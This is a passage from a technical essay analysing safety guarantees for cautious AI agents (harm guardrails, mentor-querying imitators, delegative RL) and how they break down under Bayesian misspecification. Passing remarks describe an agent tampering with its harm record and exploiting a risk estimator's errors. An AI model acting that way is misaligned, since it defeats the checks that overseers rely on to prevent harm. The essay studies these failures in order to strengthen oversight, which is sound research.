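Finding the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also give a cruder bound that doesn't require the top set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the truth's prior weight. If that weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the division multiplies the largest product by 20,000, so the bound will often exceed one and be useless to the designer.

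The top set also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the record of harm. If α is small enough, the theory that counts actual harm and the one that counts recorded harm will probably both stay in the top set while the recorder works. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

Unlike the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, these bounds apply to the risk of each action separately. A guardrail with C = 0.1 may approve 25 actions that each have a true risk of 0.1, and the probability that at least one of them causes harm would be about 93%.

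### Bandits that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the 10 arms had 10 binary features that the agent could see. A hidden list of 10 binary values determined which features contributed to the reward, and random noise was added. The agent favoured arms with higher expected rewards and learned about the hidden list from the rewards it received. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm. The setup imitates a conflict between safety and something the user wants more of, such as profit.

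They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of C:

- The "cheating" guardrail knew the true probability of harm. It had almost no deaths when C was small, but many at C = 0.1, because the small risks added up.
- The guardrail that averaged over the posterior had no deaths when C was small. At larger values it died often and generally earned less than the cheating one.
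- The top-set guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 0 it rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. With α near 1 it rejected little and died often, and at C = 0.1 the early deaths also began to reduce its total reward. In between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The guardrail built for independent data was about as conservative as the top-set one with a low α, although the data here were not independent.

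The agent started with equal probability on each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024, so it does not cover the middling values of α that let the agent earn a reasonable reward.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the top-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

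The true hidden list was always among the agent's 1,024 hypotheses, so the experiment measures what the agent gives up by being cautious when realizability holds. It can't show how the guardrails work under misspecification.

Bengio and colleagues name six open problems. One bears directly on realizability. A full theory of the world would be too large to work with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need to give prior weight to a single correct model of everything. Another problem is approximation error, because in practice a neural network would estimate the probabilities, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit its mistakes. The other four are limiting overcaution, estimating the posterior efficiently, finding a cautious theory quickly enough to use at run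 time, and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability.

### An agent that trusts what its advisor might do

Suppose a machine has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other permanently ends all rewards. A learner that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out by pressing one. But if it knows that its advisor understands the machine, it can let the advisor press a button and then copy that choice.

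*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into an algorithm. The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis pairs a possible set of environment laws with a possible advisor policy. The environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. These assumptions are much more restrictive than those for the other agents, which allow history-dependent environments.

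The advisor must also be "ε-sane", which means that in every state he avoids actions that destroy long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. This includes states that only the agent's behaviour would lead to. Kosoy therefore assumes away the worry about a supervisor who takes over from a dangerous position.

At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the agent acts, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor would never take the action under any one of these hypotheses, the agent delegates to him and watches what he does.

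Delegating is always informative, because the remaining hypotheses make different predictions about the advisor. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty over its N hypotheses, and each delegation removes at least a minimum amount on average, so the expected number of delegations is limited.

The agent also permanently discards any hypothesis whose posterior falls below a threshold η, because otherwise a single absurd hypothesis could keep forcing it to delegate. The probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is about 1% when N = 1,000 and η = 0.00001. But the upper bound on the expected number of delegations is proportional to ln N/(ηε), so with the same N and η, and ε = 0.1, it would be on the order of seven million.

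Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1. For suitable choices of η and T, and a discount factor γ close enough to 1,

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

C is a fixed constant, A is the number of actions, and t̄ reflects how harmful non-fatal mistakes are. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls tenfold, but the number of times it may need to delegate rises about tenfold. Kosoy's result therefore gives a rate of convergence, which Cohen and Hutter's performance results do not. The agent also comes close to the best possible policy even if its advisor is far from optimal.

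A designer can't easily make this hypothesis class enormous in the hope that it contains the truth, because the regret bound grows a little faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. The error bound for ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only with ln N. With 1,000 hypotheses, even if C were 1, the regret bound would be uninformative until 1 − γ was below 10⁻¹⁸, which corresponds to planning about a billion billion steps ahead.

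The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What must be in the class | What triggers deferral or refusal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The demonstrator's true policy | Top models disagree about what the demonstrator would do; the agent queries with the leftover probability | Querying becomes rare, and events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely, with high probability if α is far below w(π^d) |
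| Guardrail (Bengio and colleagues) | The true theory of the world, including the correct meaning of harm | The most cautious plausible theory puts the risk of harm above C | With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the top-set estimate, if α is below δ times the truth's prior weight |
| Delegative agent (*Delegative Reinforcement Learning*) | The true environment paired with the advisor's true policy, in a finite class where every advisor is ε-sane | Some remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action | Regret against the best policy shrinks as the agent plans further ahead, with a limited number of delegations |

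## What happens when the truth is missing?

Each of these safety bounds depends on the prior weight of the truth. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)) for the pessimistic agent and α/w(π^d) for the imitator. As the weight shrinks, these limits rise above 1 and become uninformative. If the weight is zero, no positive α is small enough for the guardrail's bound to hold.

When the truth is missing, the theorems no longer cover the agents, but this doesn't prove that the agents become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues give an example simple enough to calculate what an agent would do. A coin is fair, but the learner has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability p or with probability 1 − p. Each has a prior of one half, and the truth has a prior of zero. They don't specify p, so the calculations below use 0.7.

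### Two wrong coins

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, the lead is a random walk that drifts arbitrarily far in both directions. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

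More data makes the swings wider. After 10,000 flips, about half of all runs favour one of the two wrong hypotheses by at least 10²⁵ to 1. Yet both hypotheses have a KL divergence from the truth of about 0.087 per flip, so the evidence favours neither on average. Statisticians have a general theory of such overconfidence. Updating more slowly, at any fixed rate, would only delay the swings.

A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 drops one hypothesis from its top set as soon as the lead reaches 4 in either direction, which puts the odds at about 30 to 1. The top set holds a single wrong hypothesis in about 76% of runs after 100 flips and about 98% after 10,000. With only one hypothesis in the set, there is no disagreement, so the agent registers no uncertainty.

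Now suppose that tails causes harm, so the true risk of each flip is 0.5. A guardrail with α = 0.05 keeps the same top sets as the pessimistic agent. While both hypotheses are in the set, it uses the higher estimate, 0.7, which is above the true risk. When only the 70% coin is left, its estimate falls to 0.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.4 would approve the flip. Only the 70% coin is left in about 38% of runs after 100 flips and 49% after 10,000. Whatever positive α the designer chooses, the estimate will eventually be too low with probability one. If the truth were in the class and α were small enough, the estimate would probably never be too low.

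The guardrail for independent data does no better, although the flips are independent. Its proof relies on the true theory eventually reaching the highest posterior and keeping it. With two wrong coins, the guardrail underestimates the risk whenever heads lead tails by two or more, and this keeps happening however long it runs.

### Where the proofs fail

The safety proofs show that the truth stays in the top set because one divided by its posterior doesn't grow on average. In this example, the same argument fails for the best of the wrong hypotheses. For the 70% coin, one divided by the posterior starts at 2, then falls to about 1.43 after heads or rises to about 3.33 after tails. A fair coin makes these equally likely, so the average after one flip is about 2.38. The average weights each outcome by its probability under the fair coin, but the denominator contains its probability under the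 70% coin, so the two don't cancel as they do for a true hypothesis.

The performance proof fails earlier, at the step that uses a positive weight on the truth to show that the posteriors converge in the real world and not just in the agent's own predictions. An agent with the two wrong coins is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 70% or 30%, and gives probability zero to the actual share of 50%. A result that has probability one under its beliefs may therefore never hold in reality. The next lemma, that every hypothesis either merges with the truth or loses all its posterior weight, also fails, because neither coin merges with the truth or loses all its weight.

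These failures can also make the agent more willing to act without asking for help, if every top hypothesis overrates the same plan. Suppose it can repeatedly bet on the coin, earning 1 for heads and almost nothing for tails, or decline and earn 0.6. With both hypotheses in the top set, the worst-case value of always betting is about 0.3, so it declines. With only the 70% coin left, betting seems to be worth 0.7. A mentor who knows that the coin is fair would decline, so the agent calculates that following him would earn only 0.6. It therefore bets without calling him and earns about 0.5.

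Unlike the imitator, the pessimistic agent can recover, because it sees the result of every flip and a long enough run of tails will bring the other hypothesis back.

### An imitator that stops asking

The coin can represent the mentor's policy. For example, our trainee's supervisor might have two equally good ways to begin an inspection, which we can call heads and tails, and pick one at random each time. The imitator's α is 0.001, and it has two models of the supervisor. He chooses heads 70% of the time in one model and 30% of the time in the other.

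While both models are in the top set, the imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities the models assign it, 0.3, and queries the supervisor with the remaining probability, 0.4. It chooses heads by itself with probability 0.3, and the supervisor adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is 0.5, the same as if the supervisor had made every choice.

Every query gives the imitator one more flip. When heads and tails differ by 9, the odds reach about 2,050 to 1, and the less probable model drops out of the top set. A random walk takes 9² = 81 moves on average to get that far from its starting point, so this takes an average of 81 queries, or about 200 steps in total. With only one model left, there can be no disagreement, and the probability of querying falls to zero. Because the imitator learns only from queries, it stops learning and chooses the same favourite 70% of the time forever.

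Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. They also prove that over t steps, the KL divergence between the histories under the imitator and the demonstrator grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step shrinks to zero. The stuck imitator diverges by about 0.082 per step indefinitely. Events that are very unlikely under the mentor can become routine. For example, the mentor has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing the same option at least 600 times in 1,000, but the stuck imitator is almost certain to do so.

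Adding the fair coin to the class fixes this. With a prior of one third on each policy, the top-set theorem guarantees that the true policy stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − 0.001 × 3 = 0.997. This imitator also stops asking, usually within about 200 queries, but by then it has learned to choose each option half the time. Because both imitators ask for a while and then stop, someone who watched only the number of queries might conclude that both had learned the job.

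The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the supervisor always chooses the opposite of what he chose the last time the imitator asked. The lead then never exceeds 1, neither of the two original models drops out, and the imitator queries 40% of the time forever. This couldn't happen if the true policy were in the class, because the sum of the cubed query probabilities would have to be finite.

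### Does the best approximation help?

Cohen and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that the imitator will keep certain bad events unlikely if its best approximation does. A small change to the coin shows that this conjecture would need further conditions.

Suppose the supervisor chooses heads 51% of the time. The 70% model is then a slightly better approximation than the 30% model. Let the bad event be that at least 60% of the first million choices are tails, which is practically impossible under both the supervisor and the 70% model. The imitator stops asking once one model gets far enough ahead, and because the 70% model's advantage is so small, the 30% model often gets there first. With α = 0.001, the imitator settles on the 30% model in about 41% of runs, and in those runs the bad event is practically certain.

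A smaller α helps, but slowly:

| α | Lead at which one model drops out | Average queries before this happens (fair mentor) | Chance of settling on the worse model (51% mentor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 81 | 41% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17 | 289 | 34% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 39 | 1,521 | 17% |

Bringing the last figure below 1% would require an α of about 10⁻⁴². If the class contains a true model, the designer can choose α from that model's prior weight alone, but if it contains only approximations, a safe α also depends on how clearly the best one outperforms the others, which the designer can't calculate without knowing the truth. The conjecture may well hold when the best approximation outperforms the others by a wide margin, but this hasn't been proved.

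### Losing the hypothesis that foresaw the danger

In the examples so far, chance decided which wrong hypothesis survived. But a useful hypothesis can also steadily lose posterior weight for reasons unrelated to danger.

Suppose the trainee records a boiler's pressure every minute and has two hypotheses. The first correctly implies that restarting the boiler could fill the house with carbon monoxide, but its model of the pressure gauge is slightly wrong. The second models the gauge better but implies that restarting is harmless. She never restarts the boiler, so she can't learn from the readings which hypothesis is right about the danger.

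If the first hypothesis fits each reading worse than the second by 0.001 nats on average (nats are units of log-likelihood using natural logarithms), its odds against the second shrink by a factor of e^(0.001·n) after n readings. They fall by a factor of a million after about 13,800 readings, which takes less than ten days. This difference in fit is tiny, about the same per flip as the difference between believing that a fair coin lands heads 52.2% of the time and believing that it lands heads half the time.

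Extreme caution only delays the point at which the guardrail drops the first hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start with equal odds, even a guardrail with α = 10⁻¹⁴ would drop the first after about 32,000 readings, or a little over three weeks. An accident might restore it, since the accident would have been very unlikely under the second hypothesis, but the guardrail was supposed to prevent the accident.

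This is probably the most worrying way for misspecification to cause harm, because it doesn't require bad luck or a strange environment. Most of an agent's data will be about ordinary things, so when every hypothesis is somewhat wrong, accuracy about ordinary things largely determines which ones survive. If one hypothesis is true, no rival can fit the data better on average, so the true hypothesis survives, including its correct warning.

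The warning disappears because the hypothesis that contains it has the poorer model of the gauge. If the class also contained a hypothesis with the same warning and the better gauge model, the pressure readings wouldn't change the ratio of its posterior to that of the complacent hypothesis, and a cautious enough agent would keep both.

### When a wrong class does no harm

A cautious agent can be safe even when the truth is missing from its top set. The guardrail's estimate is high enough if at least one hypothesis in the set assigns the danger at least its true probability, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. With two wrong coins in the top set, the guardrail estimates a risk of 0.7 when the true risk is 0.5, so it's overcautious but safe. Similarly, the imitator's own choices never make an action too likely if, for each action, at least one top model assigns it no more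 than its true probability.

The difficulty is keeping such a hypothesis in the set. Sometimes the martingale argument does protect a wrong hypothesis. Take the earlier coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with hypotheses of 50% and 60%. At each flip, the odds of the 50% coin against the 60% coin change on average by a factor of

0.7 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × (0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.96.

This is below one, so the reciprocal of the 60% coin's posterior shrinks on average, and that posterior will probably never fall far below its prior. For coins, this argument works when the wrong hypothesis lies between the truth and every rival hypothesis. It fails for the 70% and 30% coins because the truth lies between them.

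A hypothesis that survives may still underestimate the risk of harm. If heads causes harm, the 60% coin underestimates the risk, at 0.6 instead of 0.7. If tails causes harm, the same hypothesis overestimates the risk, at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the misspecification is harmless. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to determine which one the agent is in.

The pessimistic agent has a stronger defence, because its class contains altered copies of its hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses only μ_E, the zero-reward copy of the true environment, but the agent would avoid E just as firmly if its top set contained the same kind of copy of any other hypothesis. Suppose every hypothesis is a program, the prior halves with each extra bit of length, and a 50-bit addition turns any program into its copy for E. Each copy starts with 2⁻⁵⁰ of its original's weight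 and makes the same predictions until E happens, so until then the copies together hold at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the posterior. If 1 − β is smaller than 2⁻⁵⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶), the models outside the top set have too little posterior weight to include all the copies, so at least one copy must be in the top set. The agent will therefore never be the first to cause E, even if the truth is missing.

This argument doesn't use w(μ), but it needs a single lower bound on the ratio between copy and original across the whole class, which Cohen and Hutter don't assume. It also proves nothing about performance, so an agent this pessimistic might call its mentor forever.

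More importantly, the 50-bit addition has to recognize E from the history and the proposed action. That's realistic if E is "the agent sends a command to open the gas valve", but much harder if E depends on consequences, as in "the agent takes an action that will probably kill someone". An addition to the true model could use that model's predictions to recognize E. An addition to a model that predicts the relevant consequences wrongly would need to contain its own accurate model of them. If no program within the class's computing limits can predict those consequences, none can recognize the event either.

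## How overconfident does Bayesian inference become when every model is wrong?

How overconfident the posterior becomes depends mostly on the hypothesis class. In a smooth family with a few parameters, the posterior settles on the best approximation, and its width is usually wrong by a fixed factor. In other classes, the posterior can put nearly all its probability on a bad model even though the class contains a better one. If the class is infinite, this can continue indefinitely as data accumulates.

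### The right place and the wrong width

Berk (1966) proved the general result that, when the true model is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to it in KL divergence. If several models tie, as the two wrong coins do, the theorem doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them.

For a family with a continuous parameter, the posterior's spread around the best value also matters. Suppose the trainee is estimating the average carbon monoxide level in a kitchen. Her meter's readings scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 2 parts per million, but she believes the figure is 1. After 100 readings, her posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, while her estimate varies from one set of 100 readings to another with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of her posterior, therefore contains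 the true average only 67% of the time. After 10,000 readings, the interval is ten times narrower but still contains the true average only 67% of the time.

If a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters is correct, its posterior becomes approximately normal as data accumulate, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) describes how credible intervals then also work as confidence intervals, which contain the true parameter as often as they should. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006, 2012) extended this theory to wrong models. The posterior still narrows in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, although the proofs need stronger conditions. *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016) adds that a wrong model's credible intervals have the right centre but may have the wrong width.

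*Variational bagging* (2025) gives the two covariances that cause the mismatch. In terms of n observations, they are

covariance of the posterior ≈ V⁻¹ / n

covariance of the estimate across datasets ≈ V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n

V measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at the best parameter. D is the covariance of a single observation's log-likelihood gradient at that parameter. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, V equals D and the formulas agree. For the trainee's meter, V is 1 and D is 4, so her posterior variance is 1/n when it should be 4/n.

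A wrong model can make intervals too wide as well as too narrow, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out. If the meter's real standard deviation were 0.5, her 95% interval would contain the true average 99.99% of the time. She could correct the width by estimating D from her readings. However, Hoff and Wakefield (2012) warn in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* that intervals built on an estimated sandwich may perform poorly in small samples.

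A factor-of-two error in the standard deviation matters much more to someone who needs to be extremely cautious. To leave a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true average, the trainee would extend her interval by 4.89 of her calculated standard deviations in each direction. That is only about 2.45 true standard deviations, so she would miss the true average about 1.4% of the time, 14,000 times as often as she intended. The pessimistic agent may need a top set that covers all but one ten-billionth of the posterior, and probabilities that small are very sensitive to a wrong width.

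### Near-certainty about the wrong tree

Biologists found more severe overconfidence when they began using Bayesian methods to reconstruct the family trees of species. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, recall that the first such calculation gave a posterior probability of 0.9999 to a tree of five great apes, from only 739 DNA sites. The tree was biologically reasonable, but the probability was uncomfortably high. Biologists now often report only the posterior probabilities below 100%, because most are 100%. Yet the preferred tree can change with the assumed model of evolution or the choice of species, and conflicting trees can't all be correct.

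One explanation is that DNA sites don't evolve independently, so treating them as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence. Yang and Zhu are sceptical, because the problem should then be worse in DNA that codes for proteins, and the evidence suggests the opposite. They propose instead that the trees are all nearly equally wrong. Each hypothesis combines a tree with an assumed process of DNA change. That process is always oversimplified, so even the hypothesis with the true tree is false.

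Yang and Zhu show that when two models are equally wrong and make different predictions, the posterior of each goes to 0 in half of all large datasets and to 1 in the other half. The two wrong coins are the simplest case, but the same thing happens when the models have parameters that are fitted to the data. Suppose measurements come from a normal distribution with variance 1. One model assumes a variance of 4 and the other about 0.39, and both estimate the mean. Both are equally wrong, so the data favour neither on average, but a large dataset will nearly always give one of them a posterior close to 1. If the first model assumes a variance of 3.3 instead, it becomes the better approximation, but after 100 measurements the worse model still has a posterior above 99% in 5% of datasets.

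For the trees, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species whose true tree they knew. Some sites evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all sites evolved at the same rate. The branch that distinguished the true tree from its two rivals was only a hundredth as long as the others. They generated 1,000 datasets for each sequence length:

| Sites per sequence | Datasets where the true tree has a posterior below 1% | Datasets where a wrong tree has a posterior above 99% |
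|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true tree, as Berk's theorem would lead us to expect. But going from 1,000 to 10,000 sites makes near-certainty in a wrong tree about four times as common. In Yang and Zhu's words, Bayesian model selection "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". At 10,000 sites, the true tree has a posterior below 5% in about a third of datasets, so an agent that ignored hypotheses below 5% would often ignore the one with the true tree.

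### A regression with exact points

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. Each of their data points has 50 inputs and one output, y. A fair coin decides which of two kinds of point comes next. After one result, every input and the output are exactly zero. After the other, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and

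y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.05. The other 46 inputs are irrelevant.

The hypothesis class contains linear models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. Each model can have any coefficients and any noise variance. The only mistake in the class is the assumption that the variance is the same for every point. The best approximation uses four inputs, has the right coefficients, and sets the noise variance to 0.025, the average of 0 and 0.05. It predicts y as well as any function of the inputs can and correctly estimates its own average squared error. The prior gives substantial weight to the four-input models.

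Averaged over 30 runs, ordinary Bayesian inference moved towards models with more and more inputs as the data accumulated, even though the exact points lie on the correct line. Until there were about 100 points, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best approximation, and it underestimated its own error. It then recovered slowly, and recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with 100 possible inputs.

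In another version of the experiment, with no exact points and a constant noise variance of 0.025, the class contained the truth. Bayesian inference did very well, and increasing the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. This weakens the usual argument for an enormous hypothesis class, because extra hypotheses can make the predictions much worse when the class doesn't contain the truth, even though they do little harm when it does.

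Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that more study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur with real data. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. A different standard prior worked quite well until they increased the share of easy points. Several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including some forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems, so the failures are not entirely due to Bayes' rule. Their proposed remedy, SafeBayes, makes the posterior respond more slowly to data.

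### Bad models that predict well together

Bayes' rule compares models by their log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) they gave to what happened. For a single regression model with noise variance σ²,

expected log-loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ · ln(2πσ²).

For any fixed σ², the model with the lowest log-loss also has the lowest squared error. Bayesian prediction is guaranteed to have a log-loss close to that of the best model, but this doesn't guarantee that its squared error is close too, because the formula applies only to individual models and Bayesian predictions come from a mixture of them.

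Models with many inputs can fit the noisy points closely, so their noise variance can be small. Nearly all of them predict that y is close to zero when the inputs are zero, but their predictions differ elsewhere. Their mixture is therefore very confident at the exact points, where the inputs are zero, and less confident at the others. The real data have this pattern, but no single model in the class can reproduce it, because each model's noise variance is constant across inputs.

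A made-up example shows how this can improve the mixture's log score. Suppose the mixture's variance at the exact points is 0.0025, a tenth of the best approximation's. It then gives those points about 3.2 times the probability density, so it gains 1.15 nats at each. Suppose that at the noisy points its variance is 0.025, the same as the best approximation's, but its less accurate predictions raise the expected squared error from 0.05 to 0.08. It then loses 0.03/(2 × 0.025) = 0.6 nats at each. Overall, the mixture gains about 0.28 nats per point, even though its average squared error is 0.04 and the best approximation's is 0.025.

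Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss would let someone store the data in a shorter code. It should almost never happen when the prior and the models are right. If a model drawn from the prior generates the data, the probability that the mixture's total log-loss beats that model's by K nats is at most e^(−K). In one of their runs, the mixture led the best approximation by more than 30 nats after about 90 data points. The bound for a lead that large is about one in ten trillion.

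The safety proofs for cautious agents use essentially the same inequality to show that a true model probably stays in the top set. In this run, the best approximation fell more than 30 nats behind the mixture, so its posterior density was less than a ten-trillionth of its prior density. All the models that had fallen at least this far behind together held less than a ten-trillionth of the posterior, so even a very pessimistic agent could have ignored the best approximation.

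### An endless supply of lucky classifiers

Bayesian inference eventually recovered in the regression experiment. But Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification* that it may never recover with an infinite model class, even a countable one.

In their construction, each example has a yes-or-no label and an endless list of yes-or-no features. Each classifier predicts the label by copying one feature. Suppose the first classifier is wrong 20% of the time and all the others 30%. The worse classifiers are always right on an easy 40% of examples and guess independently at random on the other 60%. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a probability model by assuming it has a constant error rate, unknown in advance.

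About 600 of the first 1,000 examples are hard. A given guesser has a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of getting all of them right, but one of the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so guessers probably will. If the prior declines slowly along the list, that guesser's prior weight is also around 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. It has made no mistakes, so it can give the labels a probability close to one. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes and can give the labels a probability of at most about 2⁻⁷²². The lucky guesser's posterior weight is therefore larger by a factor of roughly 2¹²², and smaller corrections don't change the outcome.

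The lucky guesser is still wrong on 30% of new examples. Once it has made enough mistakes, another guesser with a perfect record so far takes its place, and the posterior never returns to the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, a Bayesian learner can be wrong almost 36% of the time, however much data it has. This holds even if the good classifier starts with 99% of the prior. The data contain enough information to find it, because a simple non-Bayesian rule converges to the best classifier. The rule adds a suitable penalty for low prior weight to each classifier's observed error rate.

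Approximate realizability, measured by KL divergence, doesn't prevent this failure. Suppose the best classifier misclassifies only 1% of examples. Its probability model is then within 0.056 nats per example of the truth, closer than a fair coin is to one that lands heads 70% of the time. The Bayesian learner can still misclassify about 4% of examples, however much data it sees.

### What can be said for ordinary Bayes

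Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable, even if overconfident posteriors result from "user error" in leaving out the true model. They point out that biologists have spent three decades developing sophisticated models of DNA change. The designer of a cautious agent is in a similar position, and blaming the designer for an incomplete hypothesis class doesn't make the agent any safer.

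A better defence is that ordinary Bayes predicts well when the goal is low log-loss. Grünwald and van Ommen agree, and would use it unchanged for that purpose. But the log-loss guarantee covers only the mixture, whereas the imitator and the guardrail act on the most cautious estimate among their top models. If the mixture predicts well only because its members' errors cancel out, these agents may benefit little from its accuracy.

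In some classes, the posterior does settle on the best approximation. Grünwald and Langford describe two kinds of condition that theorists usually assume. The class may be simple, for example with a fixed, finite number of parameters, though settling can take a long time even then, as it did with the simulated trees. Or the class may be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

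Convexity helps because a mixture can't then be closer to the truth than the best member is. Let ν* be the closest hypothesis to the truth μ, and ν any other. Replacing a small share ε of ν* with ν changes the KL divergence at an initial rate of 1 − [the average under μ of ν(x)/ν*(x)]. If no mixture is closer than ν*, this rate can't be negative, so

the average under μ of ν(x)/ν*(x) ≤ 1, for every ν in the class.

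When observations are independent, this condition repairs the martingale argument. One divided by the posterior of ν* never grows on average, so the best approximation has the same protection against being dropped as the truth would have had. The pair of coins at 30% and 70% fails the condition when the real coin is fair, because an equal mixture of them is a fair coin.

The class doesn't have to be convex for this to work, as long as no mixture of its members is closer to the truth than the best member is. Grünwald and van Ommen call this benign misspecification. But a designer can't check for it without knowing the truth, and making the class convex is often impractical. In their regression problem, convexity would require allowing the noise to follow any mixture of normal distributions.

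Even a convex class guarantees only that the posterior favours the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Grünwald and Langford warn that when all mixtures are added to a set of classifiers, the distribution closest in KL divergence may classify worse than the best original classifier.

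## Can a generalized Bayesian update repair the overconfidence?

A learner can reduce its overconfidence by giving each observation less weight, but this can't make up for a missing hypothesis. The simplest method raises every likelihood to a power η, the learning rate. The result is a generalized posterior:

w_η(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h)^η / [the sum of w(ν′) · ν′(h)^η over every ν′ in M]

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Using a value in between, which statisticians call tempering, moves the learner part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. With η = 0.5, a trainee who watched the boiler cut out would have posteriors of about 0.55 for the thermostat, 0.27 for the pressure and 0.18 for the flue, instead of the 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31 given by Bayes' rule.

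In simple cases the right η corrects the overconfidence completely. The trainee assumed a standard deviation for her carbon monoxide meter that was half the real value, so her posterior variance was a quarter of what it should have been. Setting η = 1/4 makes the variance four times larger, and her 95% interval then contains the true average 95% of the time. But η stretches the whole posterior in the same proportion, so if she were overconfident about one quantity and underconfident about another, no single η would correct both.

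### Why a lower learning rate can help

Tempering can also protect the best approximation in the class, ν*, from losing its posterior weight to worse hypotheses. With independent observations and ordinary Bayes, the martingale argument protects ν* only if the average under μ of ν(x)/ν*(x) is at most 1 for every rival ν. The generalized posterior needs a weaker condition:

the average under μ of [ν(x)/ν*(x)]^η ≤ 1, for every ν in the class.

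If ν* has a strictly smaller KL divergence than a rival ν, and their likelihood ratios are bounded, a small enough η always satisfies this condition for ν. When the supervisor chooses heads 51% of the time and the two models predict heads with probability 70% and 30%, the condition holds for any η up to about 0.047. If he chooses heads exactly half the time, the two models have equal KL divergence and no positive η works.

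Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain the same idea differently. When η is small enough, the generalized posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior for a different, artificial set of models, and that set contains the truth. Nobody could write these models down, because their definition includes the true distribution. Calculating the limit of 0.047 likewise requires knowing the 51%, so in practice a designer has to choose η from data.

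### SafeBayes

An obvious approach is to pick the η that gives the agent's overall predictions the lowest log-loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to select an η close to 1 and doesn't fix their regression problem, because the bad models there predict well as a mixture. Their SafeBayes algorithm scores the models individually instead:

1. List some candidate learning rates, from 1 downwards.
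2. For each η, go through the observations in order, computing the generalized posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. At each observation, calculate the expected log-loss of a single model drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add up these losses, and keep the η with the lowest total. If there is a tie, keep the largest.

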